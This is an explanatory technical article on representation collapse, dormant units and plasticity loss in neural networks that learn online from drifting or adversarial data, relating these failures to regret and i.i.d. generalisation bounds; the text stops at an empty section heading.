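# Representation collapse in online learners when data drift or are chosen by an adversary

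## What is representation collapse, and what is an online learner?

Representation collapse occurs when a neural network's internal features lose distinctions between its inputs. In the extreme case, every input produces the same features. More often, the features still vary, but only along a few of the available directions. An online learner updates on data as they arrive, instead of training once on a finished dataset. Both ideas apply when a neural network keeps learning while in use, as in a robot that learns from its own movements or a recommender that adapts to its users' changing tastes.

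Much of machine learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each sample is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. An online learner cannot rely on this assumption because its data may drift, depend on its own earlier actions, or be chosen by an adversary to do damage. Under these conditions, a network's features can degrade during training and may not recover when the data change again.

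### The online protocol and its streams

A network that makes predictions has two parts. A feature map f turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector z = f(x) of d numbers, and a prediction layer turns z into an answer, usually through a weighted sum. The vector z is the representation, and its d entries, each the output of one unit, are the features. The prediction layer receives only z, so if f maps two inputs to the same z, they get the same answer however the prediction layer is retrained.

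*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) sets out the standard protocol for online learning. In each round, the learner receives an input and predicts its label, using only what it saw in earlier rounds. It then sees the true label, incurs a loss that grows with its error, and updates. For a neural network, the update is typically a gradient step, a small change to every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The protocol contains no assumption about where the inputs and labels come from. If the labels are coin flips, no learner can predict them better than chance, so theorists compare the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. They call the difference regret.

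Online problems differ in how the data stream is generated. An i.i.d. stream is the easiest kind, and a single pass through a well-shuffled dataset comes close to one. A temporally correlated stream has the same mix of items in the long run, but neighbouring items resemble each other, like successive frames of a video. For example, a household robot may see every room over a month but only the kitchen during one hour, so every gradient step in that hour uses kitchen data.

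In a drifting, or non-stationary, stream, the mix of data changes, gradually or suddenly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, created abrupt drift by switching the language of ordinary text. They trained models on five billion tokens (word fragments) of English, then five billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. Drift can affect the inputs or the answers. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent which learns by trial and reward faces both at once: its inputs change because its current behaviour determines what it encounters, and its training targets change because it computes them from its own changing estimates of future reward.

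The hardest streams come from an adversary. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. An adaptive adversary, as *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines it, chooses each day's losses on that day and may take all the learner's past actions into account. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) treats the oblivious adversary as a restricted version of the adaptive one. Foster and Rakhlin consider a learner that always predicts the more frequent label so far and breaks ties in favour of 0. Even an oblivious adversary can make this learner err in every round, using the fixed sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Because the learner follows a known deterministic rule, the adversary can work out its predictions in advance without observing it, though observing does help against a learner that randomises.

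Each kind includes the easier ones as special cases, so a guarantee that holds for every adaptive sequence also holds for a video or a shuffled dataset. It also holds for data that react to the learner without being chosen to harm it. Foster and Rakhlin recommend the adversarial framework for such data, which evolve by processes too complicated to model.

### Collapse and the effective rank

To see whether features have collapsed, one passes N inputs through the network and asks how the resulting vectors spread around their mean z̄. Their covariance matrix records this:

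C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

Each eigenvalue of C is the variance of the features along one direction. In complete collapse, all inputs map to the same point and C is zero. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ but lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions, so some eigenvalues are zero. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found dimensional collapse in SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. After 100 passes through the ImageNet photographs, the network's output vectors had 128 entries, but some of the 128 eigenvalues of C had fallen to zero. ImageNet is a fixed dataset, so collapse can happen without a changing stream of data.

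Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a direction as collapsed once its eigenvalue drops below a small threshold. The paper also cautions that a low-rank output does not imply low-rank features in earlier layers, because a layer can discard directions that are still present in the previous layer.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that complete collapse reduces a classifier's accuracy to 1/N when it has N equally frequent classes. A partial collapse that merges two classes lowers accuracy by roughly 1/N. Such a merger may not reduce the count of directions, since the remaining classes may still spread out widely. Conversely, ten inputs mapped to ten different points along a single line remain distinct, although only one eigenvalue of C is nonzero.

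Ordinary matrix rank is a poor gauge here because it gives a direction with a trace of variance the same weight as a dominant one. The usual substitute is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007 and which *OpticalRec* (2026) writes out in full. Put the features in a matrix with one row per input, take its singular values σᵢ (which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its principal directions), and turn them into shares:

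pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank about 1.18, while the ordinary rank is still 4. More generally, if K directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly K, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes. The same holds for the participation ratio, 1/Σᵢ pᵢ², a related measure that never exceeds the effective rank.

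Published values of effective rank are not always comparable. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses two versions. One takes the singular values of the raw feature matrix. The other first centres and standardises the features, then squares the singular values, which turns them into variances. Squaring alone can change the result substantially. For example, singular values in the proportion 7 : 1 : 1 : 1 give an effective rank of 2.56 unsquared and 1.33 squared. Without centring, features that have all collapsed onto one non-zero point score 1, the same as features spread along a line through the origin. Some papers also apply the formula to weights. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) computes it for both weight matrices and activations, and only the activation figure describes the representation.

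### Dormant and dead units

A different family of measures works unit by unit. Sokar and colleagues score unit i of a layer with H units by its average activation relative to that of the layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ( (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| )

Here hᵢ(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and E is the average over inputs. The formula makes the scores within a layer average 1 (in the paper's text, they sum to 1). A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. If a layer's four units have average activations of 2, 1.2, 0.78 and 0.02, the layer's mean is 1, so these are also the scores. The last unit is then dormant at τ = 0.025 but not at τ = 0.01. Sokar and colleagues used the first threshold in one of their experiments, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the second in their language-model study.

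A dead unit is the limiting case of a dormant unit and outputs zero on every input. Dead units matter most in networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and otherwise output zero. A ReLU unit's slope is also zero wherever its output is zero, so a dead one receives no gradient through its incoming weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues caution that with smoother activation functions, dormancy means that a unit contributes comparatively little, not that it is completely inactive.

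The score is relative, so a layer whose units all fade in proportion shows no dormancy. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) instead uses a fixed cut-off, for example an activation below 0.00001, which would register such fading. Both counts depend on the test inputs. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell as a network trained on a set of images that grew from 5 classes to 100, partly because a larger test set is more likely to contain an image that activates a given unit. The study therefore used a network that started afresh as its baseline.

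A nearly silent unit can still learn if it receives a gradient, which allows it to recover, so *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a unit as inactive only if its activation and gradient are both zero. An active layer can also lack varied features. If all its units carry the same signal, none is dormant, but the effective rank is 1. These measures describe a network's current state and don't reliably predict how well it will learn next.

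### Neighbouring failures

Discussions of representation collapse often include three other failures. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of plasticity as the point when a network can no longer acquire new information as effectively as a freshly initialised network of the same design. Other papers compare the network with its own earlier state instead. Catastrophic forgetting is a drop in performance on old data after training on new data. Prediction collapse occurs when a classifier stops predicting some classes that still occur in the stream.

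Plasticity is harder to measure than forgetting, which a simple re-test can reveal, because plasticity concerns training that has not happened yet. After each cycle of languages, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the stream never contained, recorded how quickly the error fell, and discarded the copy. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) defines a k-step gain as the expected drop in loss on the new task after k gradient steps, divided by the initial loss. Neither definition involves features or drift, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw plasticity decline even in three small models trained on an unchanging mixture of the eight languages.

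A toy network shows that each failure can occur alone. Each input consists of two numbers, u and v, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally frequent. A linear layer computes two features, z = (z₁, z₂). When intact, they equal (u, v) and have an effective rank of 2. The output is tanh(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b), where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, and its sign is the predicted class. The network learns by taking gradient steps on the squared error.

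Collapse can occur alone. Suppose the labels have always equalled u, and the features have shrunk to (u, 0), with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0. The effective rank is 1, but the network predicts every label correctly, on old and new data, and its predictions include both classes. It can also still learn, because a₂ is not zero and so a gradient reaches the weights that feed the second feature. If the labels switch to v, the output's first move towards v is as large as in a network with intact features and a = (1, 0).

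A learner can also *lose plasticity* without its representation collapsing. Here the features are (u, v), but a₁ has grown to 100, while a₂ and b are zero. Predictions of u are again perfect. But the gradient has the slope of tanh as a factor, and at ±100 that slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸⁰, so the weights stay where they are if the labels switch to v.

In the case of forgetting alone, the labels used to follow u and now follow v, and a has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Accuracy on the old labelling has dropped from 100% to 50%. Both features are intact, the learner still predicts both classes, and it could relearn the old labelling by gradient steps at the usual speed.

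*Prediction collapse* can occur alone. The labels depend on u, but an untrained network with a = (0, 1) and b = 0 predicts from v and is right half the time. When b rises to 1.5, the output becomes positive for every input, although half the inputs belong to the negative class. Accuracy is still one half, so the network has forgotten nothing. The features are intact, and the gradient towards u is almost as large as before.

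Wang and colleagues make the same point about plasticity with a larger construction. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network can have features of nearly full effective rank, about 98.6 for 100 inputs, and still make no progress on a two-class task at any learning rate. In their construction the output weights are zero and the two classes have the same average feature vector, so the gradient is exactly zero. A wide enough network with random hidden weights removes most of the loss in one step, with high probability. Wang and colleagues call the construction stylised, and it doesn't show how often trained networks end up in such a state.

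In real networks the failures are harder to separate. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units from game-playing agents during training and saw no effect on the agents' scores, so those units did not contribute to current performance. But a network with many dormant units was less able to learn something new. When it was trained to imitate a stronger agent, it got worse as training went on, while a fresh network steadily improved. This comparison does not isolate the dormant units as the cause, since a trained network differs from a fresh one in many other ways.

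Representation collapse is different from neural collapse and model collapse. In neural collapse, each class's features converge to a single point late in a classifier's training, while the classes are well separated. Model collapse usually means that generative models degrade when they train on their own output, though Yao and colleagues also use the term for collapsed representations.

Neural collapse also shows why low rank is not a fault in itself. A classifier that maps each of ten classes to its own point needs at most nine directions once the features are centred, and any others are irrelevant to the task. But Joudaki and colleagues argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on a fixed dataset causes trouble on a changing stream, because it also pushes the network towards states from which gradient descent cannot recover the lost directions. Zhu and Jin connect the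 same shortage of directions to forgetting, reasoning that a network that cannot add directions has to overwrite the ones it has. They report that forgetting and falling effective rank are strongly related across four architectures, but this correlation does not establish which causes the other. The toy network shows how their mechanism could work. If its second feature is replaced with a dead ReLU unit, its predictions are as good as before while the labels follow u. When the labels switch to v, the network can still learn them, but only by turning its one live feature from u to v, after which it gets u right half the time.

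## What do regret and i.i.d. guarantees promise, and what do they leave out?

The main guarantees of learning theory limit a learner's prediction errors but place no condition on its features, so a learner can satisfy them even after its representation has collapsed. Their proofs also rely on assumptions that a neural network trained on a changing data stream does not meet.

### The i.i.d. guarantee

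A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Let F be a finite set of classifiers. For each classifier f in F, let R̂(f) be the fraction of n training examples that it gets wrong, and R(f) the probability that it gets a new example wrong. If all the examples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) )

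For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points.

The proof uses both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Because the training examples come from the same distribution as the new example, R̂(f) equals R(f) on average. Because the training examples are independent, their chance deviations tend to cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). Summing this probability over all |F| classifiers gives the bound. If a household robot trains in the kitchen and then works in the bedroom, R̂(f) no longer has to equal R(f) on average. Even if the robot stays in the kitchen, 10,000 successive video frames may show only a few dozen separate scenes, so the deviations cancel much less than they would across 10,000 independent examples.

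Most useful classes are infinite, so theorists replace |F| with the number of ways F can label n inputs. The VC dimension d of F is the size of the largest set of inputs that F can label in every possible way. For n ≥ d, F can label n inputs in at most (2en/d)^d ways, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible labellings when n is large. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2024) restates this classical bound. The gap then shrinks roughly as √(d ln n / n), and any class of finite VC dimension is learnable from i.i.d. data.

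The proof also requires a class F that does not depend on the data. If a network learns its features, F has to include every function the network could have learned, not just the prediction layers that could be fitted to its final features. Even a bound for this larger class does not rule out collapse. After complete collapse, a classifier for two equally frequent classes is wrong about half the time on both training data and new data, so the gap between the two error rates is close to zero.

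### The regret guarantee

Regret compares the learner with a competitor on the same data, so its definition needs no distribution. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a course on machine learning, write static regret after T rounds as

R_T = Σₜ fₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ fₜ(θ)

Here θₜ is the learner's parameter vector in round t, and fₜ is that round's loss function. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed θ or falls below it.

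Online gradient descent moves θₜ a small step against the gradient gₜ of fₜ, then returns to the nearest point of an allowed set B if the step has left it. The notes assume that B is convex, that no vector in B is longer than R, and that each fₜ is convex and has gradients no longer than L. Let θ* be the best fixed choice. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θ*) ≤ gₜ·(θₜ − θ*)

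Returning to a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. With step size η, each update therefore satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²L²

Rearrange this for gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) and add up all T rounds. The intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

R_T ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ*‖²/(2η) + ηTL²/2

If the learner starts at zero, ‖θ₁ − θ*‖ is at most R, and the step size η = R/(L√T) gives

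R_T ≤ RL√T

With R = L = 1, total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. The proof does not assume independent data or a fixed distribution, but it does need convexity, which makes it possible to use the gradient at θₜ to compare the loss there with the loss at a distant point θ*.

Regret also depends on the choice of algorithm. MIT's notes describe a learner that always picks the parameter with the lowest total loss so far, which is a standard way to learn from i.i.d. data. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and let the losses be 0.5θ, −θ, θ, −θ and so on. The sum of past losses alternates between 0.5θ and −0.5θ, so the learner jumps between −1 and 1 and loses 1 in every round after the first. Always choosing 0 would have given a total loss of 0. Online gradient descent avoids this problem because its steps are too small for such jumps.

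### Thresholds and the bisecting adversary

Some classes are easy to learn from i.i.d. data and impossible to learn online. A threshold classifier on [0,1] answers 1 if x ≤ θ and 0 otherwise. The class of all thresholds has VC dimension 1 because we can choose θ to give a single input either label, but no θ labels the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1.

Suppose the inputs are i.i.d. and a true threshold determines the labels. A learner that always uses a threshold consistent with past labels can err in round t only if the new input is closer to the true threshold than all earlier inputs on its side. At most two of the first t inputs are the closest on their side, and each of the t is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of a mistake is at most 2/t. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than 15 expected mistakes.

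An adaptive adversary can force a mistake in every round by contradicting each answer the learner gives. It first presents 0.5. If the learner answers 1, the adversary gives the label 0, so the threshold must lie below 0.5. It then presents 0.25. If the learner answers 0, the label is 1, and the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The adversary presents 0.375 next and keeps halving the remaining interval. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, although some threshold fits every label. Randomising helps the learner only partly, because an oblivious adversary can still choose the labels in advance by coin flips, halving the interval as before, and any learner is then wrong in half the rounds on average.

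The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can play this game while some classifier in the class still fits all the labels. For thresholds it is infinite. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) recall the classical result that a class is learnable against unrestricted adversaries, oblivious or adaptive, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. They describe such classes as somewhat contrived.

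The √T bound for gradient descent is consistent with this result because it applies to convex losses such as squared error, not to the number of mistakes. The output of a linear predictor with bounded weights changes gradually with its input, so as the adversary's inputs get closer together, even the best fixed predictor has substantial squared error on them. A learner can therefore predict badly and still have low regret.

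Small neural networks are as hard to learn online as thresholds if any deviation from the correct output counts as a full mistake. In *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) consider networks with two ReLU units, bounded weights and a single number as input. Under this loss, the adversary can force mistakes without limit, even when one such network fits every label.

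### Restricted adversaries

Inputs in real streams rarely keep halving a learner's uncertainty at ever finer scales, so theorists have studied adversaries with less control over the inputs. In Blanchard's smoothed setting, the adversary picks a distribution for each round's input, but that distribution can give any region at most 1/σ times the region's probability under a fixed base distribution. At σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears.

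The restriction defeats bisection. Suppose the base distribution is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.01. After ten halvings, the interval that could contain the threshold is about 0.001 wide, so the adversary can place the next input in it with probability at most 0.1. Four more halvings reduce that probability to less than 0.01.

For a class of VC dimension d, Blanchard gives an algorithm that requires neither σ nor the base distribution as input and has regret at most of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors in T. He also proves that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better, even if the labels are noiseless and come from a function in the class. Adversarial inputs therefore multiply the regret bound by √(1/σ), which is 10 at σ = 0.01. If the learner is given the base distribution, regret usually depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), which is about 4.6 at the same σ, but few learners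 on a real stream would have access to that distribution.

Another restriction suits a stream that moves between a limited number of environments. In *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023) allow the adversary at most K different input distributions. These can differ by any amount, and the stream can switch between them any number of times. They prove that regret of order √(K·T·d·log T) is achievable when K is small enough relative to T, and that the dependence on K is unavoidable. I.i.d. inputs correspond to K = 1, so the bound is ten times larger with 100 environments than with i.i.d. inputs.

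Wu and colleagues also show how a method designed for i.i.d. inputs fails when the inputs come from only two distributions. The method divides time into epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, it groups classifiers that agree on every input so far and keeps one from each group. If two classifiers agree on input A but disagree on input B, and the stream contains only A for many epochs, the method keeps just one of them. When B arrives, the discarded classifier may be the correct one. A network makes a similar error when it drops a feature that past data did not require but later data do.

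Blanchard and Kpotufe characterise which restrictions on an adversary make learning possible. An adversary can force errors only where classifiers that still fit the data disagree, so learnability depends on how much probability the allowed distributions can put on those regions, and for how many rounds. For linear classifiers, a restriction makes the whole class learnable exactly when it makes the threshold problem learnable along every direction. One algorithm can then succeed under every such restriction without knowing which one applies. Their procedures are mostly too slow to use, though they can be efficient for some classes, including linear ones.

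### When the network learns its features

Blanchard and Kpotufe list the last layer of a neural network among the linear classes their results cover. The results apply to that layer on top of a fixed feature map. With fixed features z, a prediction a·z is linear in the weights a, and its squared error is convex in a. If the network also trains the weights that produce z, the two sets of weights multiply each other, and the squared error is no longer convex in the weights.

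The smallest example has one feature weight w and one output weight a. The input and the label are both 1 in every round, so the loss is (aw − 1)². The loss is 0 at (a, w) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero. Gradient descent started there never moves, loses 1 in every round and has regret T after T rounds. Its feature is 0 for every input, so its representation has collapsed completely. If w were fixed at 1, gradient descent on a would soon reach the right answer. The example rules out a version of the √T theorem without the convexity assumption, but it doesn't show that training usually fails, because random initial weights would avoid this starting point.

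The difficulty comes more from the algorithm than from the class of networks. For squared loss and labels that some network with k ReLU units fits exactly, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its total loss over an unlimited number of rounds to about k², up to logarithmic factors in the input dimension. Squared loss is small when a prediction is close to the label, so the result for exact answers does not apply. However, their learner may be impractical to compute. Under an assumption from complexity theory, they also show that for two or more units, no fast learner that always predicts with a network from the class can keep its total loss well below the input dimension. For a single ReLU unit, they give an efficient algorithm whose total loss never exceeds a constant.

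The gradient-descent theorem still applies to the prediction layer of a deep network if we treat the features as part of the data. In round t, the layer receives a vector zₜ from a feature map that may itself be changing. The squared error is still convex in the layer's weights a, so if the features stay bounded, online gradient descent on a has regret of order √T, however the feature map changes. But the competitor is now the best fixed prediction layer on the same features z₁, …, z_T. It can't use any distinction between inputs that the features have lost.

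### Low regret with collapsed features

Suppose each input consists of two independent signs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is x₂ for 5,000 rounds, but the learner's features have collapsed to x₁ alone. Since x₁ carries no information about the label, the learner predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1 in every round, or 5,000 in total.

The best competitor with the same collapsed features uses a weight a on x₁. Its total loss is

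Σₜ (a·x₁ − x₂)² = 5,000a² − 2aS + 5,000

where S is the sum of the products x₁x₂ over all rounds. The best weight in hindsight is S/5,000, and it reduces the loss by S²/5,000. The expected value of S² is 5,000, so this weight saves only 1 on average, by fitting a chance correlation. A competitor that can use x₂ has a loss of zero.

| Competitor | Its total loss | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight on x₁ | about 4,999 | about 1 |
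| Best fixed weights on x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 5,000 |

The learner has done almost as well as its features allow, but no better than a constant guess. If it trained its weight on x₁ by online gradient descent within [−1, 1], the theorem would limit its regret against the collapsed class to 283. Its actual regret is far below that limit, so measuring regret would not expose the problem. A practitioner can detect it by comparing the learner's loss with that of a predictor that uses the raw inputs or a fresh network's features.

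### Static and dynamic regret

In that example, enlarging the comparison class exposes the collapse, but this may not be enough on a changing stream. Suppose the label equals x₁ for 5,000 rounds and then x₂ for another 5,000. The learner predicts x₁ perfectly in the first block but loses x₂ from its features, so it predicts 0 in the second block. Its total loss is 5,000. The best fixed predictor with access to both features is about (x₁ + x₂)/2. Its average squared error is one half in both blocks, so it also loses about 5,000, and the learner's static regret is close to zero even against the full class.

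Dynamic regret allows the competitor to change. For a sequence of parameters u₁, …, u_T, it is

D_T = Σₜ fₜ(θₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(uₜ)

A competitor that switches from x₁ to x₂ at the right moment has no loss, so the learner's dynamic regret is 5,000. If the competitor could change freely in every round, no learner could keep up with it. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore include the path length, the total distance that the competitor moves:

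P_T = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖

The earlier proof needs only one change. Each time the competitor moves, its squared distance from the learner can grow by at most 4R times the length of the move. With the best step size, this gives

D_T ≤ L√( T(R² + 4R·P_T) )

Setting P_T to zero recovers the static bound. In the example, the competitor moves once, from weights (1, 0) to (0, 1), so its path length is √2. For a learner with both features intact and weights of length at most 1, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 1,760, which is less than the collapsed learner's loss of 5,000. Tuning the step size for this bound requires knowing the path length in advance.

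*Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* gives a bound without the factor √T. It concerns learners that train on a smooth surrogate, such as logistic loss, while their real objective is to make few mistakes. The paper points out that guarantees against a fixed competitor break down when every fixed competitor's surrogate loss grows in proportion to T, as it does in the two-block example. For any sequence of competitors with total surrogate loss F_T, it bounds the learner's total target loss (for instance, its number of mistakes) by

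F_T + C(1 + P_T)

where C is a constant. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on F_T and P_T is tight. On intact features, one switch adds little to this bound, however long the stream. On features that have collapsed to x₁, a competitor can match the labels of the second block only by flipping its weight between +1 and −1 about every other round. Its path length is then about 5,000. A competitor that stays still avoids this cost but has a large F_T. So the bound remains true after a collapse but no longer guarantees good predictions.

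### Forgetting under a valid bound

Regret counts each round's loss when that round happens, so it does not measure how well the final predictor does on earlier inputs, even when the problem is convex and the features are fixed. *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2025) gives an example with embeddings, learned vectors that represent categories such as products or users. To save memory, the model in the paper lets different categories share entries in one table.

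The example has two categories and a table of three numbers, e₀, e₁ and e₂, which all start at zero. The prediction for category 0 is e₀ + e₁ and should be 1. The prediction for category 1 is e₁ + e₂ and should be −1. A long block of category 0 moves e₀ and e₁ to 1/2 each. A long block of category 1 then lowers e₁ and e₂ by equal amounts until they sum to −1, which leaves them at −1/4 and −3/4. The prediction for category 0 has now fallen from 1 to 1/4, a squared error of 9/16. Training on all the data together would fit both categories, for example with the values 1, 0 and −1.

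Yet the learner's regret is small. Its loss is half the squared error, and with a step size of 0.1 the total over both blocks is about 4.5, however long they are, because the error shrinks geometrically within each block. The best fixed table has no loss, so average regret tends to zero as the blocks grow. Li and colleagues call the damage forgetting, and the term fits because the embeddings still separate the two categories. The forgetting is also temporary in this linear model. If the two blocks kept alternating, the prediction error at the start of each block would fall from 3/4 to 3/8, then 3/16, and so on.

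Sharing embeddings causes a similar problem on real data. Li and colleagues streamed random batches of the Adult dataset, which is used to predict from demographic data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Average accuracy with shared embeddings was 82.2% with one training pass over each batch and 71.1% with fifteen. With fifteen passes but a separate embedding for each category, it was 84.2%, so sharing accounts for most of the loss. The model had seen every category before the stream began. Li and colleagues propose keeping a probability distribution over the embedding table and updating it by Bayes' rule. If the update is exact, the order of the data doesn't affect the result.

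### Does a regret bound protect against distribution shift?

A regret bound holds for every sequence, but it covers average performance over a long sequence, as Paul Christiano pointed out in an online discussion of his AI alignment research agenda. The agenda relies on such guarantees when it trains models to check other models, and a commenter had suggested that they might make a learner immune to changes in the data. Christiano replied that a system that trains for a while and then goes into use could perform arbitrarily badly until it receives corrective data, and that for a catastrophic failure, the correction may come too late.

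The commenter then proposed a way round this. If total regret can never exceed a certain amount, a learner that has already used up that amount in training should have almost none left for deployment. Christiano agreed with the logic but thought the plan infeasible, because one would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake during training. The commenter pointed out that if the learner's regret is 1,000 below the bound, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this too, but noted that 1,001 attempts, which might be a tiny fraction of all training, would still guarantee one good answer. That defence works for a task that one can easily repeat many times, but not when a single error does lasting damage.

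The commenter also observed that regret is relative to a comparison class, while users care about the correct answer, so one also has to show that some member of the class performs well. Christiano agreed, and in his argument this is what it means for a task to be not too hard. Collapse threatens that premise if the class consists of prediction layers on the learner's current features, because the class can contain a good predictor at the start of a stream and none later.

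Regret theory's worst-case bounds are still valid, and they cover drifting and adversarial data that i.i.d. bounds exclude. They compare the learner's predictions with those of a class of predictors, and if that class is rich enough, collapse raises regret. In the two-block example, a learner would have to recover x₂ to keep its dynamic regret low against predictors that use both features. The standard proof does not bound this regret for gradient descent on a deep network. Stronger results exist for streaming principal component analysis and for linear features that several tasks share, while methods such as LeJEPA constrain the features directly through the training objective.

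Whether gradient descent on deep networks achieves low regret in practice is then an empirical question. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that the evidence so far was consistent with low regret for a learner that retrains on each new distribution until its error stops falling. Sokar and colleagues later found a loss of plasticity in game-playing agents, which gives reason to doubt that regret stays low when the network continues training from its current weights.

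## Why does gradient descent lose features on a changing stream, and why do they not come back?

Gradient descent removes features that the current task does not use, because they add to the error. The network can relearn these features later unless its units have become inactive on every input or have become copies of each other. The next task's gradient is zero for the inactive units and identical for the copies.

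### How a task compresses features

Take a single linear unit that receives two independent signs, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its output w₁u + w₂v is the prediction, and the label is u. Half the expected squared error is

½[(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²]

The gradient for w₂ is w₂ itself, so with a step size of 0.1 each step multiplies w₂ by 0.9. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it remains. The unit responded to v at first, but v only added noise to the predictions, so training erased the response.

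If the labels switch to v, the gradient for w₂ becomes w₂ − 1, which is close to −1, and the unit regains v as quickly as it lost it. So compression alone doesn't explain a lasting loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and empirical evidence that deep linear networks in general keep their plasticity, which suggests that the nonlinear units of ordinary networks are part of the cause.

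When the outputs of two linear units are added, the task's gradient depends only on the sum of their weights on v. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in the prediction, so the gradient does not change them. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still drives them toward zero. If it shrinks weights by 0.1% per step, any difference between the two units falls to about 0.005% of its original size in 10,000 steps. The units then have nearly equal weights on u and are near copies of each other.

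### Units that freeze

A ReLU unit outputs h = max(0, w·x + b), and the prediction layer multiplies h by a weight a. Let e be the amount by which the prediction exceeds the label. For half the squared error, the gradients are

∂L/∂w = e·a·s·x

∂L/∂b = e·a·s

∂L/∂a = e·h

where the slope s is 1 if w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise.

A single large step can make such a unit output zero on every input. Suppose x consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel brightnesses, and w = (1, 1), b = 0 and a = 2. On the input (1, 1) the unit outputs 2 and the prediction is 4. The labels have just changed, so the correct answer is now 1 instead of 4, and e = 3. With a step size of 0.5, both incoming weights and the bias fall by 3, to w = (−2, −2) and b = −3. Now w·x + b is at most −3 on every possible input, so h and s are both zero, which makes all three gradients zero whatever the labels.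 Many small steps in the same direction can have the same effect, but an abrupt change in the labels makes large errors, and therefore large steps, more likely.

A saturated tanh unit is only approximately frozen, because its slope is tiny but never exactly zero.

A ReLU unit that is dead on past inputs may wake on new ones. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* gives a condition under which it will not. Let m be the unit's margin, meaning that w·x + b is at most −m on all old inputs, and let Δ be the largest distance from any input in either the old or the new dataset to the nearest input in the other. The unit stays dead if

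m ≥ Δ‖w‖

In the example, m is 3 and ‖w‖ is about 2.83, so the unit stays dead if inputs shift by up to about 1.06. A new input of (−1, −1) is 1.41 from the nearest old one and gives w·x + b = 1, so the unit becomes active again. In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are the previous layer's features, which change during training, so a dead unit there may become active again even if the data stay the same.

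### Units that become copies

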